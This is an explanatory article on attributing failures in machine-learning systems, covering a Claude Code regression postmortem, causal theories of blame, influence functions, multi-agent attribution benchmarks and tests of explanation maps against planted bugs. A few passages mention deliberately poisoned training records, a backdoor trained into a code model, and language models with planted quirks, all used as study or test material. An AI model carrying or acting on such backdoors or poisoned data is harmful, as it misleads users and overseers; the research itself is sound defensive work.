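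The system prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt, so no one could have judged it fully by reading that line alone.

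The deletion of old reasoning involved an ordinary software bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each change. To reduce the cost of resuming a session after more than an hour, engineers meant to delete the older reasoning once. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program could delete even the reasoning behind the current step. As Claude continued, it had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive.

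Anthropic says this bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the interface through which it sends requests to the model, and the reasoning feature. Human and automated code reviews missed it, as did several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code changes again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

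Even so, this is a weak example of a failure without a faulty part. The engineers intended one deletion and the program made many, so an inspector who knew what they intended and had enough of the code could have rejected the instructions Claude Code sent. The fault was an ordinary programming error, though the connections between the components made it hard to find.

The best existing category for the deletion bug and the system prompt is Adebayo and colleagues' "test-time contamination", which includes both domain shift and mismatched pre-processing. In $f_\theta(x)$, the input $x$ includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Claude Code assembles this input, and a mistake in assembling it can spoil the answer even if the model processes the input correctly.

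This category describes the deletion bug well, because the model received conversations with important parts missing. It fits the system prompt less well, because a request for short replies is not necessarily unusual for a model and may have made the work worse because the model followed it. It does not fit the change in reasoning effort at all, since the input was intact and only a setting had changed. We could count the setting as model corruption by including every choice about how to run a model, but then a deliberate decision to give faster answers would be in the same category as a broken chip.

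## What it means to trace a failure to one source

Sorting failures by origin assumes that each failure has exactly one. Written out as an argument, the assumption has three premises:

1. Every failure has a fault whose removal would have prevented it.
2. There is only one such fault.
3. That fault sits in one stage of the pipeline, such as the training data, the training method or the serving software.

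If all three premises are true, every failure belongs to exactly one stage. They are nearly true when a mistake in the serving code resets the top layer of the birds-and-dogs network. Correcting the code and reloading the saved weights would stop the failures, but no change to the training data would do so. However, each premise has exceptions, some of them common.

### No cause, two causes and "the" cause

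Some failures are not caused by a fault. Two patients with identical records may have different diseases, so even the best possible classifier will be wrong about one of them. If we called the missing information a fault, every failure would have a fault by definition, and the premise that failures come from faults would not help an engineer.

The first premise also fails when two faults are each enough to cause the failure, which philosophers call overdetermination. The premise relies on what lawyers call the but-for test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The philosopher David Lewis built an influential theory from this idea in 1973. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. By the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, because the house would have burned down without it.

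The same thing can happen in a trained model. Suppose the birds-and-dogs network has a reset top layer and also receives pixel values on the wrong scale, and either fault alone would make it classify a certain dog as a bird. An engineer who repairs only one fault will still see the wrong answer, and may conclude that the repaired part was never faulty.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a weaker test, in which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. Each fire is a cause under this test, because together with dry timber it was enough to destroy the house, and dry timber alone was not. Both faults in the network are causes too. But the test gives up the first premise, since something can be a cause even if removing it would not have prevented the result.

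The second premise is false when a failure needs two causes together, as with the bird on the lawn. Either changing the background or training the network not to rely on sky would have prevented the mistake.

People still tend to name one cause in such cases. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but we usually blame the spark, because oxygen is always there. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build this habit into a formal theory. They cite experiments in which people's judgements about causes depended on what they considered typical or normal. In their theory, causation comes in degrees, and a ranking of situations by normality helps determine which cause counts most.

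Norms matter especially when the cause is an omission. The birds-and-dogs network failed partly because nobody added photographs of birds on lawns to its training set. We blame the developers for this, rather than anyone else, because choosing the photographs was their job.

The third premise does not hold when the fault is a mismatch. For example, if the training code and the serving code pre-process data differently, changing either one would solve the problem, and neither has to be wrong on its own.

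### Inspection, repair and swapping

Engineers have three working tests for naming a source. They can inspect each part for defects, find out which repairs remove the failure, or swap one part for a counterpart and leave the rest alone. These tests can disagree even when the engineers know everything they could want to know. Suppose a team measures a classifier's error with sound and flawed training data, using two training methods:

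| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound data | 5% | 5% |
| Flawed data | 25% | 6% |

The failing system uses flawed data and method A. An inspector would reject the data but would probably accept method A, which performs as well as method B on sound data. The repair test barely distinguishes between the data and the method as the source of the failure, because switching to sound data would reduce the error to 5 percent and switching to method B would reduce it to 6 percent.

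The result of a swap depends on where it starts. If we start from sound data and method B and put in one suspect part at a time, the flawed data alone adds 1 point of error and method A alone adds 0. Both together add 20 points, so their combination adds the other 19:

$$25 - 6 - 5 + 5 = 19$$

This is an interaction effect, so it can't be attributed to either part alone. If we start from the failing system instead, switching to sound data removes 20 points and switching to method B removes 19. These add up to 39, although the error rose by only 20, because either change removes the whole interaction. Shapley values would split the interaction equally, attributing 10.5 of the 20 points to the data and 9.5 to the method.

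We can also use the table to find the minimum number of individual failures that had two causes. Suppose the failing system gets 250 of 1,000 test inputs wrong. With sound data, the same method gets only 50 wrong, so fixing the data would have prevented at least 200 of the 250 failures. Switching to method B instead would have left at most 60 of them, preventing at least 190. The two groups of prevented failures must overlap by at least 200 + 190 − 250 = 140 inputs. More than half of the failures therefore had two causes, and removing either one would have prevented them.

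Norms can still determine which cause people name. If nearly every team uses method A without trouble, people will blame the flawed data. If all data of this kind have such flaws, and teams usually use method B to protect against them, people will blame the team for choosing method A.

Each test has its own weakness. Inspection needs a rule that the part breaks, and there may be none. A repair can work without changing the faulty part, as with the Waterbirds repairs to the data, the loss and the weights, or the workaround that hid a fault in Anthropic's servers. The result of a swap depends on the counterpart chosen. If method A were compared with a third method that had 15 percent error on the flawed data, method A would be responsible for only 10 points.

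### Tracing failures to training examples

Failure attribution means assigning a failure, or a share of it, to a source. One family of tools looks for the source among the training examples. The basic question is how a prediction would change if the model had trained without a given example, which is a swap test with nothing as the counterpart. Answering it directly takes one new training run per example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining:

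$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla_{\theta} L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_{\theta} L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example and $z'$ is the case whose prediction we want to explain. The gradient on the right gives the direction in which $z$ affects the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse is used with that gradient to estimate how far the weights would move without $z$. The gradient on the left converts this movement into a change in the loss on $z'$. A positive score means that $z$ was helping, since removing it would raise the loss on $z'$. A mislabeled example that contributed to a mistake should have a negative score.

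To see how the approximation works, suppose a model has one weight and outputs it as the prediction for every input. Trained on the labels 1, 1, 1 and 5, it learns to predict their average, 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the last label is 2 − 5 = −3, and $H$ is 1. Dividing the gradient by $H$ and by the number of examples, 4, gives an estimated change of −0.75 from removing the 5. The estimated new prediction is therefore 1.25, while retraining without the 5 would give 1.

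The formula is also harder to apply to large networks. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*. To test three approximate versions, they trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain property, such as a point of grammar or a fact, and confirmed that the models learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether these sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the property. In an earlier study they cite, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

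It isn't clear that these methods beat a plain text search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that searching for matching words does better on some benchmarks and worse on others.

A newer method, *MAGIC* (2025), predicts almost exactly how a model's outputs change with its training data. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it takes a derivative through the training run to estimate the effect of each example, then adds up these effects to predict what removing a group of examples would do. But a sum of separate effects can't represent interactions between examples. If two pictures have the same wrong label, removing one may change little while removing both changes a lot, as with the two fires.

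The ranking of training examples by influence can depend on how influence is defined, even when it is calculated exactly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a model simple enough for exact calculation, trained on pictures of clothing. The ranking changed when they measured influence on the model's score for a label instead of on its loss, and again when they gave an example more weight instead of removing it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

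All of these tools hold the training method fixed. In the example with methods A and B, they could find the flawed records that raised the error under method A, but not show that the same records would have been almost harmless under method B.

### Rare cases and spurious correlations

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) is a tool designed to identify the type of fault in an image classifier. It prompts ChatGPT to list attributes that might matter for a task, such as hair colour or age for a model that detects lipstick. A second model, which can answer questions about pictures, labels each picture with these attributes. HiBug then groups the pictures by attribute and looks for groups on which the classifier does badly.

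HiBug sorts problems using two rules. If a group has a high error rate and is uncommon in the training set, HiBug labels it a rare case, meaning the classifier had too few examples of it. If the classifier's predictions correlate strongly with an attribute that shouldn't matter, HiBug reports a spurious correlation.

HiBug found the right attribute in 84.9 percent of 457 test problems with a planted or known correlation. It found the rare case or a subtype of it in 80.8 percent of 99 problems with a known rare case. These are good results for finding problems, but they don't measure how well HiBug tells the two types apart, because each type came from a separate set and nobody tested how often it chose the right type on a mixed set.

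Both rules can apply to the same failure. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, waterbirds on land are rare in the training images, and an ordinary network's predictions also depend on the background.

HiBug's own repair method picks new training pictures from the groups with the most errors, whatever the type of bug. On the lipstick task, this lowered the error rate from 9.3 to 8.3 percent, while the same number of randomly chosen pictures lowered it to 8.9 percent.

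### Finding the agent and the step

Since 2025, researchers have worked on failure attribution in multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. For example, one agent might plan while another searches the web and a third checks the result. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. They call a step decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, only the earliest counts, so each failure has a single decisive step by definition.

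The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their annotations. In the original tests, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2 percent of the time. Later results are better. The table compares FALAT, a purpose-built tool, with language models asked directly, on Who&When's short and long runs.

| Model or tool | Right agent, short (%) | Right step, short (%) | Right agent, long (%) | Right step, long (%) |
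|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1 | 25.9 | 51.7 | 6.9 |
| FALAT | 68.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The first two rows come from *FALAT* (2026) and the rest from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages in the last three rows are consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so each long run would count for 3.6 percentage points. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also missed the decisive step about half the time.

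Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of long runs but the right step in only 6.9 percent.

Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about which departure from normal behaviour counts as the cause, rather than about what happened. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule from Who&When. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent responsible for checking facts misses it, they blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. Under Who&When's rule, the blame would go to the agent that invented the fact.

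Experts without such a rule often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause a failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2 percent were marked by all three experts and 56.1 percent by only one. Some of this disagreement must reflect how many steps each expert was willing to mark, but a benchmark with a single right answer would treat most of these judgements as mistakes.

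Many failed runs have no decisive step, meaning an action that put the goal out of reach. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of a customer-service agent and found such an action in only 66 of them. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task, and by convention the failure label goes on the point where it stopped. On three test sets dominated by such failures, always choosing the last step was correct 67 to 96 percent of the time. When they tested only failures with a confirmed decisive step, this rule did little better than chance.

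Replay also lets researchers carry out a repair instead of imagining it, although a second attempt may succeed by luck. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found that rerunning a failed task from the start reproduced the same failure only 68 percent of the time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compared each repair with a placebo, the agent's original action. They asked 13 models to choose one step in each of 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop and propose a better action. They restored the run to that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. Then they did the same with the original action and subtracted its success rate from the repair's.

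The models' changes raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points over the placebo, but no model could fix five of the failures. These scores don't depend on anyone's labels, so disputed answers can't fully explain why failures are hard to attribute.

Different repairs could also fix the same failure. In one run, the agent had not sent a customer the required email. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then usually succeeded in all five attempts. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five. Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair doesn't have to be at the earliest cause.

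Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, distinguish failures that any one of several repairs would fix from failures that need several repairs together. In their small test system, two agents sent numbers to a third, and the researchers corrupted one or both messages. In eight of the 24 runs, either corrupted message was enough to cause the failure (overdetermination), so both needed repair. Restoring one message at a time identified none of these eight repairs. In another eight runs, restoring either message was enough. Testing pairs as well as single messages gave the right answer in all 24 runs. Shapley values would give each message half the blame in both situations, even though the first requires two repairs and the second requires one.

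The most reliable way to know that a failure has a single cause is to introduce that cause deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This is the version of the swap test that starts from a working system. It gives a trustworthy label but leaves out failures that need two errors.

### One label or several

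When one label isn't enough to describe a failure, investigators can separately record its origin (where the fault arose), mechanism (how the fault led to the failure), intent (whether anyone caused it on purpose) and repair (what removes it). The table applies these four labels to cases from earlier sections.

| Failure | Origin | Mechanism | Intent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network calls a waterbird in a forest a landbird | Training data and training method | Reliance on the background | Accidental | Balanced data, another loss or a new last layer |
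| Model recommends wrong warfarin doses | Training data | Learning from false records | Deliberate | Remove the records and retrain |
| Network guesses after a reset | Serving code | Random weights in the top layer | Accidental | Correct the code and reload the weights |
| Network misreads an adversarial example | Attacker's input and training design | Often fragile features | Deliberate | Adversarial training, which helps only partly |

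With only one label per failure, an investigator would have to choose arbitrarily for the first and last rows. Separate labels also let the investigator record what is known and leave the rest blank, for example by noting a repair that works without guessing at the origin.

Giving each failure four labels takes more work and leads to less agreement. If two people agree on each label 90 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four only 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of the time. Counts are also harder to interpret, because a failure with two origins appears in two totals. The labels aren't fully independent either, since knowing the mechanism often narrows down the possible repairs.

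Researchers who study agents already give a single failure several labels. *DeFA* (2026) scores the agent, the step and the type of mistake separately, and notes that some runs have more than one acceptable answer. Luan and colleagues had three people choose every category that applied to each of 536 failures, then pick one as primary. The annotators agreed on the primary category with a kappa of 0.62, so choosing a main label was still difficult even when they could record the others. A fourth person then reviewed each case, and the final set of categories differed from the annotators' combined choices in 21 percent of cases.

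A primary label is still useful because someone has to receive the bug report first. The rule for choosing it can be simple, such as "the earliest fault" or "the easiest repair", as long as everyone uses the same rule and states it. Otherwise, two teams could count the same failures and disagree about whether most came from the data.

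## Whether the categories help people find bugs

Two teams that follow the same labelling rule can agree on every label without getting better at finding new bugs. Researchers can test whether a classification helps people find bugs by planting one bug of each kind in a working model and checking which debugging tools reveal it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on explanation maps, which developers were increasingly using for debugging.

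### Four planted bugs

The simplest map, called Gradient, shows how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the Gradient maps of 50 copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one. Adebayo and colleagues tested these and about a dozen other methods.

The comparison between maps used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A map that reveals the spurious correlation should score high when compared with one that highlights only the background. A map can reveal the other bugs only by differing from the map of a sound model, so its score against that map should be low.

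| Planted bug | Maps compared | Similarity | Score that would reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model's map and a map of the background | 0.78 to 0.98 | High |
| Wrong labels | Maps from models trained with the right and the wrong label | 0.73 to 0.99 | Low |
| Reset layers | Maps before and after the reset | Stayed high for some methods | Low |
| Domain shift | Maps of clothing from a clothing model and an ImageNet model | 0.12 to 0.87 | Low |

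The maps did best on the spurious correlation, but the scores depend on how the researchers built the background map used for comparison. For the scores in the table, they weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the background without the animal, so a method scores higher partly because its own maps are similar. When they instead weighted the whole background equally, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the two with the highest scores in the table scored below 0.08.

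Wrong labels barely changed the maps. This is understandable because a map shows which parts of the picture influenced the model's output, and a spaniel is in the same place whether its label is "dog" or "bird". In a small extra test, Adebayo and colleagues got more promising results by ranking training pictures by each picture's influence on its own loss. For 50 mislabelled pictures, an engineer working down the ranking would have had to check 11 percent of the training set on average, compared with about half in random order.

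For the reset layers, the result depended on the method. Guided Backprop and several related methods discard negative signals as they work back through the network, and their maps barely changed when the top layers became random. An engineer relying on such a map would see a sensible outline of a bird even though the network's predictions were effectively random, but checking the network's accuracy would reveal the fault immediately.

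To simulate domain shift, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. With the Gradient method, the map from the ImageNet network had a similarity of 0.57 to the map from a network trained on clothing, but the two maps ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily miss a difference that they would find by calculation.

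### Fifty-four testers

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 percent of them had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

The models classified ten dog breeds. One was sound, one had a random top layer, and one was trained on entirely random labels, a much larger fault than the 10 percent of flipped labels in the bird-and-dog experiment. The researchers also used the sound model with breeds it had never seen. For the spurious model, the researchers gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, in both the training and the test pictures.

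Participants rejected the model with a random top layer, the model trained on random labels, and the sound model when it was tested on unfamiliar breeds. They mainly gave the wrong predictions as their reason, and rarely the maps. The spurious model was a better test of the maps because its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so its predictions gave little reason for suspicion.

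| Average rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious model | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, people trusted the spurious model less, and most said the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the spurious model slightly higher than the sound one.

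Every participant saw both predictions and maps, so the study can't show how much the maps added. Most people can also recognize that a prediction is wrong when a model labels a pug as a Saint Bernard. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in a task where they have no expertise.

### When the user does not know the signal

The researchers knew in 2020 that the background was the problem, but a developer usually doesn't have that information. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore examined what happens when the user doesn't know which signal to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur to the images of one class in each dataset.

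To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes and measured how often the model switched its answer to the class linked with the signal. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every signal and class. The table gives the similarity scores for the tag on hand X-rays.

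| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: spurious model and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present: normal model and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: spurious model and normal model | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present and the model used it. But they also highlighted the tag for normal models that ignored it, with scores only 0.09 to 0.21 lower. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore discard a sound model.

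The bottom row represents a developer who happens to inspect only X-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. Guided Backprop's score of 0.75 supports this conclusion, since its maps look much the same for both models. The other three scores are below 0.4, which means weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so those maps did change. But the change would be hard to use, because the developer has no normal model for comparison and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

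The maps failed to reveal blur even when the researchers knew about it. Another tool, TCAV, also failed to detect blur. With TCAV, a user collects examples of a concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Ranking training examples by influence was similarly limited because the user had to start from a picture that contained the signal.

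The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
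| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among uninformed people, each kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the model with the spurious correlation from 4 to 3. This helped somewhat, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating might well go on sale. The influential examples lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they may only have made people more cautious.

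This study comes close to testing directly whether it helps to know what kind of bug to look for. The warning alone did not help, since people who were warned but given no explanation of the model gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the normal one. Only the warned people who used TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model, and TCAV had tested for the same signal the researchers had planted.

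### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown signal even if people can't see it. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class of simple pictures of flat and three-dimensional shapes. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell, from a single explanation, which group a model belonged to, using 70 models from each group for training and the other 30 for testing. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

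| Explanation | Flat: square | Flat: stripe | Flat: noise | 3D: square | 3D: stripe | 3D: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 80 | 83 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Influential training examples | 89 | 88 | 80 | 68 | 87 | 70 |
| Extracted concepts | 72 | 71 | 74 | 60 | 72 | 57 |

The classifier was right at least 98 percent of the time with Integrated Gradients maps of the three-dimensional shapes, even when the picture lacked the signal and came from an unrelated class. A person could not recognise anything in those maps as a warning.

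Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores in the 2022 study. They simulated heat maps of pure noise, which contain no information about a model, and these scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct map. Their own classifier scored 51 percent using the same maps. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between noise and real maps, so a score that indicates success on one set of pictures may be meaningless on another.

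The reply shows convincingly that the information exists, but it does not solve the developer's problem. The classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same planted signal. A developer facing an unknown signal has no such collection and would have to guess the signal to build one.

Newer tools have the same difficulty. Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to finding unknown bugs, because a user can read descriptions of the features they extract without choosing a concept in advance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used such descriptions to look for spurious features and wrong labels in datasets. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge. It describes sparse autoencoders as promising when the spurious feature is simple, but notes that they often fail on data outside the training distribution.

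*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested interpretability tools on language models with planted quirks and found that the results depend strongly on how the researchers trained the quirk into the model. In its test of sparse autoencoders, the judge already knew the quirk when deciding whether a feature was relevant. This is a fair way to check whether a relevant feature exists, but recognizing one that way is much easier than picking it out from many others without knowing what to look for.

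### How realistic are the test bugs?

If results depend on how researchers plant a bug, it matters whether planted bugs resemble real ones. The planted sky and bamboo backgrounds predicted the label perfectly. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the hospital predicted the diagnosis imperfectly, and many regions of the image showed which hospital it came from. A map for a model that relied on the hospital would probably be harder to read than one that highlights a plain sky.

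Instead of planting faults, researchers can collect ones that developers have reported, but these collections have problems too. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, first released in 2024, examined 490 faults from five collections and found 305 suitable for analysis. Two researchers independently compared each one with its source, usually a question on Stack Overflow.

| Condition | Faults that met it (of 305) | Share (%) |
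|---|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 161 | 52.8 |
| The fix matches the source | 222 | 72.8 |
| The training data match the source | 219 | 71.8 |
| The training data are realistic | 130 | 42.6 |
| All four | 47 | 15.4 |

One case came from a user's question about a model that predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative, because its output layer could not return negative numbers. The user's data on the toxicity of chemicals was not available, so the collection's version trained the model on the list of correct answers from the question, split into eight columns. The fault in the code was real, but the task no longer made sense.

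In another case, a user's digit classifier was only 10 percent accurate because the code rescaled the training labels instead of the test pictures. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95 percent. The collection's version of the fix also changed two layers and the batch size, so a tool that found only the original mistake might appear to have missed part of the fault.

The 15.4 percent figure is somewhat unfair because almost half of the 305 faults come from a collection about arrays of the wrong shape, where realistic data hardly matter. Only one fault in that collection met all four conditions. Without the collection, 46 of 163 faults qualify, or 28 percent. When the researchers tried to reproduce the realistic faults, they dropped the conditions on data for the wrong-shape faults. They reproduced 49 of 90, and 46 of those behaved consistently over 20 runs. In nine of the failed attempts,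 the fixed model was not significantly better than the faulty one.

Four of the five collections also came from researchers evaluating their own debugging tools. They often had to fill in missing code or data, and may have unintentionally done so in ways that suited their tools.

### Comparing planted and real faults

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, from December 2025, measured how closely planted faults resemble real ones. It used 86 real faults, 67 in training code and 19 in training data. The code faults came with fixed versions. For the data faults, the researchers tried several cleaning methods and kept the cleaned data that gave the best performance. Starting from each fixed version, they planted new faults with two tools. DeepCrime changes the data or code before training, for example by altering labels or removing an activation function. DeepMutation++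 damages the trained model, for example by shuffling some of its weights.

They trained each model five times, because training varies from run to run. For each test input $t$, let $p_t$ be the share of runs in which the planted fault spoils an answer that the fixed model gets right, and let $r_t$ be the same share for the real fault. The study calculates two measures:

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_t, r_t)}{\sum_t p_t} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_t, r_t)}{\sum_t \max(p_t, r_t)}$$

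Coupling is the share of the planted fault's failures that the real fault also causes. Overlap is the share of failures from either fault that both cause. For example, if the real fault spoils three answers with probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the planted fault spoils them with probabilities of 0.8, 0 and 0.4, coupling is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, and overlap is 0.8/2, or 0.4.

Faults planted before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults (65 percent) and the highest median overlap for 64 (74 percent), with ties counted in their favour. But even these resembled the real faults only modestly. Most types had a median coupling above 0.5, while median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. If coupling is 0.5 and overlap is 0.2, the real fault causes twice as many failures as the planted one. A tool that finds planted faults may therefore never have been exposed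 to many of the failures real faults cause.

Part of the gap may arise because DeepCrime plants one fault at a time, whereas 38 percent of the faults in the benchmark study combined several. Even with repeated use, DeepCrime could completely reproduce only 20 percent of them. We also don't know how much overlap to expect, since two real faults of the same type might cause quite different failures.

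All 86 real faults arose in the data or the code before training, which gives DeepCrime an advantage. Damage planted in a finished model might closely resemble the effects of a faulty chip or a loading error, but the study had no real examples of those. Neither study set out to cover spurious correlation or domain shift, so we know least about how realistic these planted bugs are, even though researchers have used them most to test explanations.

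### Choosing tests, comparing tools and diagnosing failures

The categories are most useful for choosing tests, because each category needs a different one. A team that relied only on explanation maps might have caught the sky background but would have missed the wrong labels. The categories are less useful for finding a particular bug within a category. A team that knows to look for spurious correlations still has to think of blur as a possible one.

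Categories also help people compare tools, because a single overall ranking would be misleading. In a 2022 test, Guided Backprop was the best of four methods at highlighting a known tag, but in a 2020 test it was one of the methods whose maps hardly changed when the model's top layers were randomized.

Tests without a planted bug can also be misleading. A common one deletes the parts of an input that a map marks as important and measures how far the model's score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model that looks for security flaws in code. Deleting the 20 percent of words that either of two methods ranked highest lowered the score by about 72 points, but deleting random words lowered it by 88.

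He and colleagues instead trained a backdoor into a model gradually and checked whether the maps shifted towards its trigger as the model learned it. In one example, the correlation was 0.98 for a gradient map and 0.61 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. They report that methods chosen this way detected spurious correlations better. The ranking might not hold for wrong labels, which left little trace in any of the maps.

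The evidence that the categories help is weakest for diagnosing a new failure, because in nearly all of these experiments the researchers knew the bug before they started. A category can still suggest an experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* examined simple classifiers, built on features from sparse autoencoders, that did badly on shifted data. The researchers suspected that some of the features were spurious, so they asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the features by relevance to the task, then tested whether the classifiers did better without the least relevant ones. The results indicated that spurious correlation was not the main reason for the failure, so the researchers could look for other causes.
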